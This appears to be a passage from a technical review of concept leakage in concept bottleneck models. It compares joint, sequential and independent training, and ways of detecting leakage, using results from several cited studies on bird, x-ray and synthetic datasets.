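Saliency maps mark the pixels that most influence an encoder's output, so a map for "wing pattern" should highlight the wings. When Margeloiu and colleagues computed such maps on CUB, both the joint and the independent encoder responded to the whole bird. Maps for "leg colour" missed the leg with each of the several saliency methods they used. The label loss can't be the only cause, because the independent encoder is trained without it.

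Furby and colleagues found the same pattern in independent, sequential and joint models. They used layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces an output back through the network one layer at a time. For the independent encoder, the most relevant point was on average about 100 pixels from the bird part in question, in images 299 pixels wide. With Integrated Gradients, the distance was about a third greater for most parts, so the results depend partly on the method. Margeloiu and colleagues warn that existing saliency methods may be poorly suited to concept bottleneck models.

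The 2023 experiments also examined which concepts the species predictions relied on. The independent head relied only on concepts predicted as present, while the sequential head often relied on concepts predicted as absent. This difference may depend more on whether the head receives probabilities or logits than on the training scheme. A concept predicted as absent has a probability near zero, which contributes almost nothing to a linear head, but its logit can be a large negative number. A joint model with a sigmoid before its head behaved like the independent model, and one without a sigmoid behaved like the sequential model.

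Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2024) created images that each show three playing cards to test whether the annotations cause the poor localisation (*Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?*). The concepts record which cards are present, and the label is the rank of the hand in three-card poker. In one version of the data, the cards varied freely. In another, they varied within the possible hands of each rank. In a third, every rank always had the same three cards, which imitates the per-class annotations of CUB.

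With varied cards, 70% to 80% of the positive relevance for most concepts fell on the correct card, compared with 30% to 40% for a network trained without a concept loss. Spreading relevance evenly over three cards would give 33%. With fixed hands, the share on the correct card was low for most concepts, even though concept accuracy was 99.99%. In that version the two and the four of hearts always appear together, so the encoder cannot learn from the data which card belongs to which concept. The few concepts it localised well, such as the four of clubs, appear in more than one kind of hand.

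The oracle impurity scores show the same pattern, at 0.19 and 0.21 for the varied cards and 0.26 for the fixed hands. A difference of this size is less convincing, because Parisini and colleagues found that the score varies a lot between repeated measurements and is well above zero even for hard models.

Chest x-rays gave a similar but weaker result. When each image had its own concept annotations, the saliency maps differed between concepts and often overlapped with the regions radiologists had outlined. This was true for joint training and for independent and sequential training, which share an encoder. When all images in a class had the same concept annotations, the maps for all the concepts highlighted much the same areas. Even with annotations for each image, on average less than 40% of the positive relevance for any concept fell inside the outlined region.

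Saliency doesn't determine leakage, because an encoder that uses the whole bird may output only the concept, and one that uses only the wings may leak the species through their exact shade. The saliency maps do suggest that varied, image-level annotations matter more than the choice between joint and independent training in getting a concept output to depend on the right part of the image.

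## What independent training costs in label accuracy

Independently trained models usually predict the label less accurately than jointly trained ones, for two reasons. The head trains on true concepts but receives the encoder's imperfect outputs at test time. It also makes little use of information about the label that the concepts lack. Only the second problem results from preventing leakage, because the first can occur even when the encoder's outputs carry no extra information.

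Suppose the severity grade of a knee equals one finding with a variance of 1, and the encoder outputs that finding plus a random error with a variance of 0.5. An independent head learns to copy its input, so its mean squared error is 0.5. A sequential head learns to move each encoder output a third of the way towards the average, which lowers the error to 0.33. This improvement comes from correcting for the encoder's random error and involves no leakage.

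A well-trained encoder already makes this correction. With squared error, its ideal output is the expected value of the finding given the x-ray, which a linear head can use without adjustment. A non-linear head can still make errors, because the grade it gives for the expected finding may differ from the expected grade. Real encoders also tend to be overconfident on images they didn't train on.

Zhang and colleagues write that independent training tends to perform worse because of this mismatch. Sequential training can suffer from it too, although they write that it doesn't. A sequential head learns from the encoder's outputs on the training images, where the encoder usually makes fewer mistakes than on new ones, so the head can also learn to rely on those outputs too much.

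### X-rays and birds

Comparing all three schemes on the same data helps separate two sources of lost label accuracy. Any accuracy that independent training loses relative to sequential training comes from the head's training inputs, and any that sequential training loses relative to joint training comes from not letting the label loss reach the encoder. Koh and colleagues measured both differences. The ranges in the table are two standard deviations over random seeds.

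| Model | Error in the x-ray grade | Share of birds misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 ± 0.024 | 0.240 ± 0.012 |
| Sequential | 0.418 ± 0.004 | 0.243 ± 0.006 |
| Joint | 0.418 ± 0.004 | 0.199 ± 0.006 |
| Joint, head receives probabilities | – | 0.224 |
| End-to-end network | 0.441 ± 0.006 | 0.175 ± 0.008 |
| End-to-end network that also learns the concepts | 0.425 ± 0.010 | 0.162 ± 0.002 |

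On the x-rays, joint training has no advantage over sequential training, so the independent model's extra error of 0.017 must come from its head. The obvious explanation is that the head is trained on true findings but tested on predicted ones, although a sequential head could also gain a little from leaked information. The gap is smaller than the variation between independent runs, so some of it may be chance.

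The independent model also did no worse than the end-to-end network. Koh and colleagues offer a partial explanation from linear regression. They assume that the $k$ concepts are a noisy linear function of an input with $d$ dimensions, and that the label is a noisy linear function of the concepts. The excess error is the error above the lowest possible. As the number of training examples grows, the ratio of the two excess errors satisfies

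$$\frac{\text{excess error, independent}}{\text{excess error, end-to-end}} \;\le\; 1 - s\left(1 - \frac{k}{d}\right)$$

Here $s$ is the label's share of the total noise variance, and the concepts account for the rest. With 10 concepts, 1,000 input dimensions and $s = 0.9$, the independent model's excess error is at most 11% of the end-to-end network's. Independent training can therefore improve accuracy when a few clean concepts contain everything relevant to a noisy label. The result doesn't apply to incomplete concept sets, because it assumes the input affects the label only through the concepts.

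On the bird dataset, by contrast, independent and sequential training are equally accurate, so what the head learns from makes no measurable difference. Koh and colleagues trained the final bird models until convergence, so the encoder probably made few mistakes on the images from which the sequential head learned. Both heads may therefore have learned from more accurate concepts than they received at test time.

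Joint training cuts the error by 4.1 percentage points relative to independent training and closes 63% of the gap to the end-to-end network. It closes only 25% of the gap when the joint head receives probabilities instead of logits.

We can't attribute the whole improvement to leakage, because the joint encoder also predicts the concepts slightly better. It gets about 3.5 attributes wrong per bird (an average concept error of 0.031), compared with 3.8 (0.034) for the other two schemes. The label loss may help the encoder learn better visual features, just as learning the concepts helped the end-to-end network predict the species. Joint training doesn't always improve concept prediction, though. On the x-rays, the joint model's concept error was slightly higher than the sequential model's, at 0.543 against 0.527.

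### Hard and soft outputs at equal concept accuracy

A later study, *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues, 2026), avoids that complication because its joint and independent models predict the concepts equally well. It tests a penalty on the information that concept outputs carry about the input. Its baselines without the penalty cover CUB, AwA2 (animal photographs) and aPY (a more varied set of photographs).

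| | CUB | AwA2 | aPY |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept accuracy, all bottleneck models | 95.6% | 97.9% | 96.7% |
| Soft, joint | 70.8% | 87.6% | 79.7% |
| Soft, independent | 63.9% | 85.2% | 79.2% |
| Hard, joint | 65.0% | 85.3% | – |
| Hard, independent | 64.4% | 83.6% | – |
| End-to-end network | 91.9% | 89.3% | 86.6% |

On CUB, label accuracy is 6.9 points lower with independent training than with joint training when concept outputs are soft, but only 0.6 points lower when they are hard. This suggests that the large gap for soft models comes from information in the probabilities that rounding removes, since a benefit from more accurate concepts should mostly have survived rounding. On AwA2, the gap shrinks only from 2.4 points with soft outputs to 1.7 with hard ones, so most of joint training's advantage there must come from something else. One possible explanation is that a joint head can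 adapt to the encoder's mistakes even when its inputs are zeros and ones. The study didn't include sequential models, which would have tested this.

The label accuracy lost to independent training also depends on how long the models train. Galliamov and colleagues trained these CUB models for 100 epochs, or passes through the data. When the soft joint model trained for 1,000 epochs, its label accuracy rose from 70.8% to 79.5%, while its concept accuracy rose by only 0.1 points. The gain in label accuracy is larger than the gap between joint and independent training, but there is no independent model trained for 1,000 epochs to compare it with.

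Such choices make it risky to compare schemes across papers. On CUB, the independent model scores 76.0% in Koh and colleagues' experiments and 63.9% with soft outputs in Galliamov and colleagues' experiments. *Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models* reports 70.4% for its independent baseline and 73.8% for its sequential nested model with all 112 concepts, but those two models also have different heads.

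### Complete concepts and simple heads

Parisini and colleagues compared soft joint models with hard independent ones on the synthetic data sets. They gave the joint models a high concept-loss weight ($\lambda = 10$ on TabularToy and dSprites, $\lambda = 1$ on 3dshapes).

| Setting | Data set | Soft joint | Hard independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete concepts | TabularToy | 98.8% | 99.0% |
| | dSprites | 93.5% | 94.4% |
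| | 3dshapes | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Concepts missing | TabularToy | 79.9% | 78.7% |
| | dSprites | 68.2% | 70.1% |
| | 3dshapes | 67.5% | 65.3% |
| Linear head, non-linear label | TabularToy | 77.6% | 71.3% |
| | dSprites | 98.3% | 92.8% |
| | 3dshapes | 99.8% | 85.4% |

When the concepts determine the label and the head can learn the rule, independent training does not measurably reduce label accuracy. The same is true for versions of the data with strongly related concepts. The encoders predict the concepts almost perfectly, so the head receives nearly the same inputs at test time as in training.

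The accuracy gaps are much larger when a linear head has to predict a non-linear label. On 3dshapes, the independent model reaches 85.4%, close to the 85.9% of a linear oracle, so its head is about as accurate as a linear head can be. The joint model reaches 99.8% because its encoder can perform part of the label prediction by distorting the concepts. The true concepts still determine the label, so a developer could keep independent training and avoid this loss of accuracy with a more flexible head, though the head's rule would be harder to read.

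The hard model's 92.8% on dSprites is puzzling, because the linear oracle for the non-linear label reached only 80.7%. If the model's outputs almost always match the true concepts, a linear head shouldn't beat the oracle by 12 points. The two measurements may have used different heads.

When concepts are missing, neither independent models nor high-$\lambda$ joint models are consistently more accurate. But the high $\lambda$ also kept the joint models from making up for the missing concepts. Low-$\lambda$ joint models made up for nearly all of them, and compared with those models, independent training would lower label accuracy by roughly 35 points on 3dshapes.

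### Removing concepts from the bird data

Espinosa Zarlenga trained soft models on CUB with each of the three schemes, using fewer and fewer concepts. The independent models lost the most label accuracy. With 22 concepts, drawn from seven of the 28 attribute groups, an independent model identified 47.6% of the birds. A joint model with 500 additional unlabelled outputs identified 73.3%, and its training also penalised label errors made when the head receives the true concepts.

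The difference of almost 26 points is the largest reported loss in label accuracy on these data, but it combines the effects of the training scheme and the extra outputs. Espinosa Zarlenga attributes the loss to information missing from the concepts, and argues that developers should allow some leakage to compensate for what is missing.

Missing information may not be the whole explanation, because the independent model's encoder also makes mistakes about the 22 concepts it does have, which it predicts with an average AUC of 0.939.

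Such mistakes matter more when there are fewer concepts. With 112 attributes, most species differ in many ways, so a head can often identify a bird despite several errors. Some species differ in only one or two attributes when there are just 22, so a single error can lead the head to predict the wrong species. If each of the 22 predictions were right 95% of the time and errors were independent, all 22 would be right for only 32% of birds. A joint model with extra outputs can bypass these errors as well as supply missing information, so a better concept encoder might remove part of its advantage.

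### Two ways to recover the accuracy

*Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) aims to close the accuracy gap without soft outputs. It attributes the lower accuracy of hard models to a concept set that may be incomplete and an encoder that predicts each concept separately, so it can't represent how concepts depend on each other.

Their hard models don't round the probabilities. They draw 200 sets of zeros and ones from the encoder's probabilities, run the head on each set and average the predictions:

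$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_c p(c \mid x)\, p(y \mid c)$$

The head therefore receives the same kind of input as in training. If the encoder's probabilities for whole sets of concepts are correct, and the concepts contain all the information the input has about the label, this average is exactly the right prediction and independent training does not reduce label accuracy. Each of the two causes violates one of these conditions.

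If a bird's wings are either black or red, but not both, and a photograph makes the two equally likely, an encoder that predicts each colour separately gives each a probability of 0.5. When each colour is then sampled separately, a quarter of the samples have both colours and another quarter have neither. An independently trained head has never trained on either combination. A sequential head that receives the probabilities can learn what two values of 0.5 mean.

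Havasi and colleagues' remedy is an autoregressive encoder, which predicts each concept from the input and the concepts already sampled. Once it has sampled "black wings", it can give "red wings" a probability near zero. They tested it on CUB and on hospital records, where the label is an early warning score from 0 to 15. The score depends on 22 concepts, such as "severe fever", which they defined from patients' vital signs. Both concept sets are complete. Concept accuracy here is the share of examples for which the model predicts every concept correctly.

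| Model | Hospital: concepts | Hospital: label | CUB: concepts | CUB: label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft, independent | 38.7% | 45.9% | 48.1% | 72.8% |
| Soft, sequential | 38.7% | 47.6% | 46.1% | 73.9% |
| Soft, joint, $\lambda = 1$ | 38.7% | 48.0% | 47.7% | 75.4% |
| Soft, joint, $\lambda = 0.1$ | 35.6% | 48.0% | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| Soft, joint, $\lambda = 0.01$ | 32.1% | 47.9% | 0.1% | 82.1% |
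| Hard, independent | 38.7% | 46.6% | 68.0% | 79.5% |
| Hard, autoregressive | 41.0% | 48.5% | 81.4% | 81.7% |

The soft models show the same pattern as Koh and colleagues' results. On the hospital records, sequential training closes 1.7 points of the 2.1-point gap between independent and joint training. On CUB, most of the gain comes from joint training with a low $\lambda$. Lowering $\lambda$ from 1 to 0.1 raises label accuracy by 7.3 points but barely changes concept accuracy, so better concept predictions can't be the main reason. At $\lambda = 0.01$, the model almost never gets all 112 concepts right but identifies 82.1% of the birds.

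The autoregressive model beats every soft model on the hospital records and comes within a point of the best one on CUB. The hospital comparison is fairer because all the models in the table trained for 20 epochs. On CUB, the soft models trained for 60 epochs with a linear head, while the hard and autoregressive models trained for 150 and 200 epochs with a two-layer head.

The soft models' low concept accuracy on CUB is more likely due to training length than to leakage, the explanation Havasi and colleagues give. In the soft independent model, the label loss never reaches the encoder, yet the model gets every concept right for only 48.1% of birds, compared with 68.0% for the hard model. The same two models tie on the hospital records, which also supports training length as the explanation.

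The majority-vote annotations in CUB also favour the autoregressive encoder, because they allow at most 200 combinations of concept values. After predicting a few concepts, the encoder can infer the species and use it to predict the remaining concepts. Its concept accuracy (81.4%) and label accuracy (81.7%) are almost equal, as we would expect if predicting the concepts amounted to choosing a species.

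Sampling also prevents leakage less reliably than Havasi and colleagues suggest. In the earlier example with hidden black wings, the encoder's probability of black wings is 0.9 for species A and 0.6 for species B. An independent head's predictions, averaged over many samples, give species A a probability of 56% when the bird is species A and 44% when it is species B, so the head identifies every bird. Each sample contains only zeros and ones, but the average over many samples reveals the encoder's probability. Some of the accuracy that these hard models recover could therefore come from leakage.

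For incomplete concept sets, Havasi and colleagues add a side channel of unlabelled yes-or-no outputs $z$, 20 for the hospital records and 100 for CUB. Training maximises

$$\sum \Big[\log p(c \mid x) + \log \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p(z \mid x)}\, p(y \mid c, z)\Big]$$

The head receives the true concepts, as in independent training, along with values of $z$ drawn from the encoder, so the label loss can shape the side channel without rewarding distortions in the named concepts. When trained on only some of the concept groups, this model matched the label accuracy of a soft joint model with $\lambda = 1$.

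A small additional network can estimate $z$ from the concepts alone, which lets the user switch the side channel off. Accuracy then fell to that of a model without one. Havasi and colleagues use the two modes to estimate a completeness score,

$$C = \frac{I(y; c)}{I(y; c, x)}$$

which is 1 when the input adds nothing to what the concepts reveal about the label. On CUB, the score reached 1 before the head's accuracy on true concepts stopped rising. Some of the later concepts, such as the colour of a hidden belly, help identify a species but aren't visible in the photograph. Annotating them improves the oracle without giving the encoder anything more to predict from.

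With the side channel on, the label no longer depends only on the named concepts. Parisini and colleagues warn that a model can rely on such a channel so heavily that it bypasses the concepts. Both remedies also take longer to train. On the hospital records, the reported times work out to about 9 minutes for the ordinary hard model, 58 minutes for the autoregressive one and over two and a half hours with the side channel.

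## Why label and concept accuracy can hide leakage

Papers that compare joint, sequential and independent training usually report label accuracy and concept accuracy. High values for both do not show that the model predicts the label from its concepts.

### What the two numbers measure

Concept accuracy measures how often an output falls on the right side of a threshold, usually 0.5. Outputs of 0.6 and 0.99 both count as "present", so a model can leak without making any concept errors, as in the beak example. AUC is a finer measure, but it only compares examples that have the concept with examples that lack it, so it doesn't measure differences within either group. Good calibration doesn't rule out leakage either. In the example with hidden black wings, outputs of 0.9 and 0.6 are the correct probabilities, but they still identify the species.

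Leakage often raises label accuracy, because the head can use the extra information in the concept outputs. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* shows both problems on two data sets. The first is Morpho-MNIST, where the concepts sort six measurements of a handwritten digit, such as its length and slant, into small, medium and large. The second is CUB with only 45 of the 112 concepts. All the heads are networks whose decisions can be written as logical rules.

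| Model | Digits: concepts | Digits: label | Birds: concepts | Birds: label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, hard outputs | 89.9% | 46.3% | 94.8% | 56.1% |
| Independent, soft outputs | 89.9% | 45.1% | 94.8% | 53.7% |
| Sequential | 89.9% | 52.3% | 94.8% | 65.2% |
| Joint, $\lambda = 100$ | 90.6% | 56.1% | 95.0% | 64.1% |
| Joint, $\lambda = 1$ | 87.9% | 95.0% | 94.8% | 69.4% |
| Joint, $\lambda = 0.1$ | 83.4% | 98.2% | 94.2% | 72.3% |

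On the bird dataset, concept accuracy varies by less than one percentage point, while label accuracy varies by more than 18. Independent and sequential models share an encoder, so concept accuracy can't reflect any difference between their heads.

On the digits, the joint model with $\lambda = 1$ gets 88% of concepts and 95% of labels right, while the model whose head receives only rounded concepts gets 46% of labels right. More accurate concepts can't explain the gap, because the joint model's concepts are slightly less accurate. Without this comparison, a reader could easily infer from the joint model's accuracies that the six measurements almost determine the digit.

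### Equal accuracy, different leakage

Parisini and colleagues picked pairs of joint models that had almost the same concept and label accuracy but responded differently to interventions.

| Data set | Model | Concept accuracy | Label accuracy | $S_{int}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabularToy | Soft, $\lambda = 5$ | 99.3% | 99.0% | 0.000 |
| | Logit, $\lambda = 5$ | 99.5% | 99.1% | 0.301 |
| dSprites | Logit, $\lambda = 5$ | 99.3% | 96.5% | 0.000 |
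| | Logit, $\lambda = 0.5$ | 99.2% | 96.5% | 0.139 |
| 3dshapes | Soft, $\lambda = 0.1$ | 100.0% | 100.0% | 0.000 |
| | Soft, $\lambda = 0.01$ | 100.0% | 100.0% | 0.674 |

The concept oracle scores 100% on all three data sets, so an intervention score of 0.674 means that the head classifies only 32.6% of images correctly when given all the true concepts. When given its own encoder's outputs, it classifies practically every image correctly. With the true concepts, the leaky models' accuracy is 69.9% on TabularToy and 86.1% on dSprites.

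Concept AUC doesn't distinguish the models either, since it differs by at most 0.003 within each pair. On TabularToy, the leaky model has slightly higher label and concept accuracy, so a developer who selects models by accuracy would choose it.

The leakage scores CTL and ICL ranked all three pairs correctly. Scores for single concepts show differences that an average hides. On dSprites, the fourth concept leaked about equally in both models, while other concepts leaked much more in one model. Because Parisini and colleagues chose the pairs for their similar accuracies, the table shows that accuracy can hide severe leakage, but not how often it does.

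### Comparing the model with a concept oracle

A concept oracle is easy to add to a paper's results because training one requires only the annotations. If a model predicts the label better than the oracle does, the model's concept outputs probably contain information that the true concepts lack.

This inference assumes that no other head could do better with the true concepts. Parisini and colleagues therefore recommend training several heads on them, starting with a linear one. If only the linear head does badly, it is too simple for the task, but if they all do badly, the concept set is probably incomplete. If a joint model beats a linear oracle but not a flexible one, its encoder may have done some of the head's computation by rearranging information that the concepts already contain, as in the earlier example of a label that is 1 when exactly one of two concepts is present.

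Comparing a model's label accuracy with that of an oracle given the true concepts can't reveal leakage when those concepts determine the label. In the usual version of CUB, the concepts identify the species, so the oracle scores 100% and no model can score higher. The comparison would miss the leakage in the 3dshapes model for the same reason.

Researchers can avoid this problem by removing concepts, but that also changes how much the model leaks. When *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* added groups of CUB concepts back step by step, the measured leakage fell. A test with few concepts may therefore overstate the leakage of the full model.

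A leaking model can also score below the oracle because its encoder mispredicts concepts. The measure that Makonnen and colleagues propose avoids this problem by counting only what the outputs add once the true concepts are known.

However, the estimate depends on the classifiers used to compute it. Makonnen and colleagues tested three kinds of classifier on synthetic outputs with 30 known levels of leakage. The estimates mostly followed the true level, but they varied between classifiers, and some were negative, which is impossible for an amount of information. XGBoost, a method that combines many small decision trees, was the most reliable.

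### Supplying the true concepts

Replacing the concept outputs with the true concepts works even when the concept set is complete. Two models from *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* show how much this can add to a comparison of label accuracies. One is a hard model, and the other is a label-free model, which passes continuous scores to its head. The table gives their label accuracy as a growing number of randomly chosen concepts are set to their annotated values.

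| Data set | Model | No corrections | 10 concepts | 50 concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Hard | 86.8% | 87.4% | 89.3% |
| | Label-free | 86.7% | 85.1% | 77.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | Hard | 62.0% | 62.6% | 64.0% |
| | Label-free | 64.8% | 64.0% | 61.2% |

On CIFAR-10, the models are almost tied without corrections, but after 50 corrections they are 11.5 points apart.

When a model performs poorly under intervention, the obvious explanation is that each correction overwrites information the label-free head was using. But a head can also lose accuracy because true concepts are distributed differently from the outputs it was trained on, or because the annotations are wrong. Parisini and colleagues therefore go too far in treating poor performance under intervention as proof of leakage.

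*Measuring What Matters* describes a control that rules out wrong annotations as the cause of a drop in accuracy. It rounds the model's own concept outputs to "present" or "absent". Rounding doesn't change which concepts the model predicts are present, so any drop must come from losing the finer differences between outputs or from giving the head unfamiliar inputs.

The benchmark used drawings of two types of robot that differ in their body parts. One label-free model used concepts proposed by a language model. On robots for which a correction was likely to change the prediction, its accuracy fell by 7.8 points when its concept scores were replaced with its own rounded predictions, and by the same amount when they were replaced with the true values. Nearly all of the drop therefore came from replacing the scores, whatever the new values were. Some of it may still be due to unfamiliar inputs,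 because each new score was set to the 5th or 95th percentile of that concept's scores.

The number of corrected concepts matters too. Derm7pt is a set of skin-lesion images in which clinicians annotated seven concepts. The benchmark used it to compare a model trained on those annotations with a label-free one.

| Concepts corrected | Clinicians' concepts | Label-free |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.0% | 69.7% |
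| Up to 1 | 72.5% | 62.4% |
| Up to 2 | 73.6% | 60.0% |
| Up to 5 | 83.8% | 60.2% |
| All | 83.8% | 68.8% |

The label-free model loses less than a point between the first and last rows but almost ten points in between, so reporting only those two rows would have hidden the larger loss. One possible reason for that loss is that a few corrections leave the head with an inconsistent mixture of true values and its usual scores. On a 25-species subset of CUB, the loss was clear at the end, with accuracy falling from 84.8% to 44.5%, although that result comes from a single training run.

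A model that does well at every step may still leak, because its head can learn to use the leaked information when it is available and the concepts when it is not. In concept embedding models, for example, a correction only selects one of two vectors that the encoder has computed from the input. If both vectors carry label information, that information survives the correction. Parisini and colleagues found such models with severe leakage and an intervention score close to zero.

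### Retraining on shuffled concepts

The shuffling test in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* moves each image's concept annotations as a set, so the concepts stay as common and as correlated as before but lose their connection to the images and labels. On CIFAR-100, where chance is 1%, models retrained on the shuffled annotations had these accuracies:

| Model | Label accuracy after shuffling |
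|---|---|
| Latent-class model | 1.0% |
| Hard joint model | 1.0% |
| Stochastic model | 5.0% |
| Label-free model | 65.3% |

The latent-class model assigns images to groups with typical combinations of concepts, and the stochastic model represents correlations between concepts with a Gaussian distribution over their logits. The label-free model scored 64.8% with the correct annotations, so that score is not evidence that it uses the meaning of its concepts.

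A low score is harder to interpret, particularly when comparing training schemes. An independent head would learn from shuffled annotations that have no relation to the label, so it would score at chance whatever its encoder did. This would happen even if the model's soft outputs leak when the annotations are correct.

A sequential head could still use small differences between the outputs, as in the experiment with odd and even digits. In a soft joint model, the label loss would keep shaping the encoder, and the result would depend heavily on $\lambda$. The paper compares kinds of model rather than the three training schemes, and it doesn't apply the test to soft joint models.

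The test also examines a retrained model instead of the original. For example, shuffling removes the reward for predicting a hidden wing's colour from the species, so the retrained encoder may not leak in this way even if the original does.

### Finding where leakage changes the prediction

The checks so far give one number for a whole data set. The method in *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* finds the groups of examples for which leaked information changes the prediction. It works in three steps:

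1. Train a decision tree on the true concepts. Each path through the tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about concepts, and each must end in a group with some minimum number of examples.
2. For each group, replace the concepts on its path with the encoder's soft outputs, and try to split the group again with the same minimum size.
3. Attach any new splits to the original tree.

The true concepts could not split the group any further, so a new split must use extra information in the soft outputs. The method measures that information by how much the split reduces uncertainty about the label. If a split divides a group into two parts that hold shares $w_1$ and $w_2$ of its examples, the information gain is

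$$IG = H - (w_1 H_1 + w_2 H_2)$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the label in the whole group, and $H_1$ and $H_2$ are its entropies in the two parts.

The paper applied this to the digits 6, 8 and 9, described by length, thickness and width. The original tree had 15 paths. Outputs from a sequential encoder extended three of these paths, and those from a joint encoder extended six. The table gives label accuracy on the affected paths, with the information gain in bits in brackets.

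| Path | True-concept tree | With sequential outputs | With joint outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 44.8% | 45.8% (0.054, 0.006) | 60.5% (0.191, 0.191) |
| 7 | 37.4% | 41.7% (0.111) | no new split |
| 9 | 52.6% | no new split | 90.7% (0.795) |
| 10 | 58.3% | no new split | 91.5% (0.715) |
| 13 | 39.2% | no new split | 82.0% (0.931) |
| 14 | 44.9% | 57.7% (0.230) | 80.7% (0.968) |
| 15 | 55.1% | no new split | 84.2% (0.911) |

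A two-way split can provide at most 1 bit of information, so the joint encoder's output on path 14 separates the digits almost as well as any two-way split could. On one of the other paths, the original tree was already right for 99.3% of examples, so leakage could improve accuracy very little.

In an example from CUB with 45 concepts, the tree could not distinguish red-bellied from red-headed woodpeckers. A leaky split separated them using the sequential encoder's probability for "solid breast pattern", which was below 70% for red-bellied woodpeckers and above 70% for red-headed ones. A user can at least read this rule and decide whether to trust it.

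Like the oracle comparison, the method finds little leakage when the concepts determine the label, because the original tree can already separate the classes. It also misses leakage that affects groups smaller than the minimum size. For joint models, it fits new trees to the outputs of an encoder trained with a linear head, so it shows what information a head could use, which may differ from what the model's own head uses.

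### When a leakage score is misleading

Scores such as CTL avoid some of these problems by examining the concept outputs directly, but they can still mislead when the label prediction doesn't depend on those outputs. *Measuring What Matters* gives an example with four models trained on the same robot drawings. The last column gives the change in accuracy when the model's own rounded predictions replace its concept outputs, again only for robots where a correction was likely to matter.

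| Model | CTL | ICL | Change with own rounded predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard concept bottleneck model | 0.052 | 0.012 | 0.0 points |
| Concept embedding model | 0.098 | 0.024 | −18.0 points |
| Probabilistic model | 0.108 | 0.041 | −17.7 points |
| Energy-based model | 0.002 | 0.000 | −6.0 points |

The energy-based model has by far the lowest leakage scores because it predicts the label from the image. It switches to predicting it from the concepts only after a user corrects one. With concepts proposed by a language model, correcting at most one concept per robot lowered the model's accuracy from 84.5% to 67.6%.

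The standard model, by contrast, has a higher CTL than the energy-based model but loses nothing when its outputs are rounded. Its head was fitted to the true concepts and apparently receives rounded predictions, so it can't use the finer differences that contribute to CTL. The leakage scores come from a single training run, so small differences between them mean little, but the energy-based model's score is about a thirtieth of the standard model's.

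### Reading a results table

The following results are invented. Three models classify images into ten equally common classes using an incomplete set of concepts. All three pass probabilities to their heads, and the best concept oracle is 80% accurate.

| Invented results | Independent | Sequential | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept accuracy | 95.0% | 95.0% | 94.8% |
| Label accuracy | 74% | 79% | 88% |
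| Label accuracy with own rounded outputs | 73% | 71% | 58% |
| Label accuracy with all true concepts | 80% | 77% | 60% |
| Label accuracy after retraining on shuffled concepts | 10% | 24% | 71% |
| CTL | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.21 |

Judging by the first two rows, joint training gains 14 points of label accuracy over independent training and costs almost nothing in concept accuracy.

However, the joint model beats the oracle by 8 points, so at least that much of its accuracy depends on information the true concepts lack. When it is given all the true concepts, its accuracy falls to 60%, an intervention score of 0.20. Accuracy falls by a similar amount when it is given its own rounded predictions instead, so wrong annotations can't be the main reason. The 71% accuracy after shuffling shows that the label loss can make the outputs encode the class even when the concepts are meaningless.

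The sequential model is harder to judge. It scores just below the oracle, which doesn't rule out leakage. Rounding lowers its score by 8 points but lowers the independent model's by only 1, although the two share an encoder. The sequential head must therefore rely on finer differences between outputs. Some of these differences may reflect uncertainty about a concept. The sequential model's intervention score of 0.03 suggests that a user who corrects every concept would lose little.

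The independent model's 80% accuracy with true concepts and 10% after shuffling result from how its head was trained, so neither is evidence that its encoder doesn't leak. The CTL of 0.06 shows that the encoder's outputs leak as much as the sequential model's. Rounding has little effect, which suggests that the head makes little use of the leaked information.

If the oracle had scored 100%, as it does on the usual version of CUB, the joint model's 88% would have looked unremarkable. The best evidence of leakage would then have been that the model's accuracy fell to 58% when it used its own rounded concept predictions.

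## Training objectives between joint and independent

Joint training causes concept leakage because the label loss acts on the encoder from the first step and the head never trains on true concepts. Several objectives change one of these conditions without making training fully independent.

### Training the concepts first

Sinha, Huai and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-based Models*, proposed a hybrid scheme that delays the label loss. Its loss is

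$$\gamma\, L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + \lambda\, L_C(g(x), c)$$

For the first half of the epochs, $\gamma$ is 0 and only the encoder trains. Then $\gamma$ becomes 1, and both parts train jointly at a lower learning rate. The table gives errors averaged over three seeds.

| Training | Birds: label | Birds: concepts | X-rays: label | X-rays: concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.38 | 0.58 |
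| Hybrid | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.40 | 0.58 |
| Sequential | 0.24 | 0.07 | 0.41 | 0.56 |

The hybrid model seems just to fall between joint and sequential training, though Sinha and colleagues consider it a good trade-off. On the birds, it achieves 60% of joint training's reduction in label error relative to sequential training, with two thirds of the increase in concept error. On the x-rays, its concept error is as high as the joint model's, and its label error is higher. Sinha and colleagues did not measure leakage.

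The second stage minimises the ordinary joint loss, so the objective does not prevent the encoder from drifting towards the outputs that joint training would produce. Only the starting point, the lower learning rate and the limited number of epochs can limit this drift. The head is also untrained when the second stage begins, so the first label gradients reach the encoder through random weights. A developer could avoid this by fitting the head to the frozen encoder's outputs before unfreezing the encoder.

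### Replacing some outputs at random

Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, let the head train partly on true concepts. In each training step, their method, RandInt, replaces each concept output with its true value with probability $p_{\text{int}}$, independently of the others. For an ordinary concept bottleneck model, the head then receives

$$\tilde{c}_i = \begin{cases} c_i & \text{with probability } p_{\text{int}} \\ \hat{c}_i & \text{with probability } 1 - p_{\text{int}} \end{cases}$$

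At $p_{\text{int}} = 0$ this is joint training. At $p_{\text{int}} = 1$ the head receives only true concepts and no label gradient reaches the encoder, which is independent training. In between, the label loss reaches a given output in only some of the steps, so the balance equation for joint training becomes

$$q - p = -\frac{1 - p_{\text{int}}}{\lambda}\,\frac{\partial L_Y}{\partial \ell}$$

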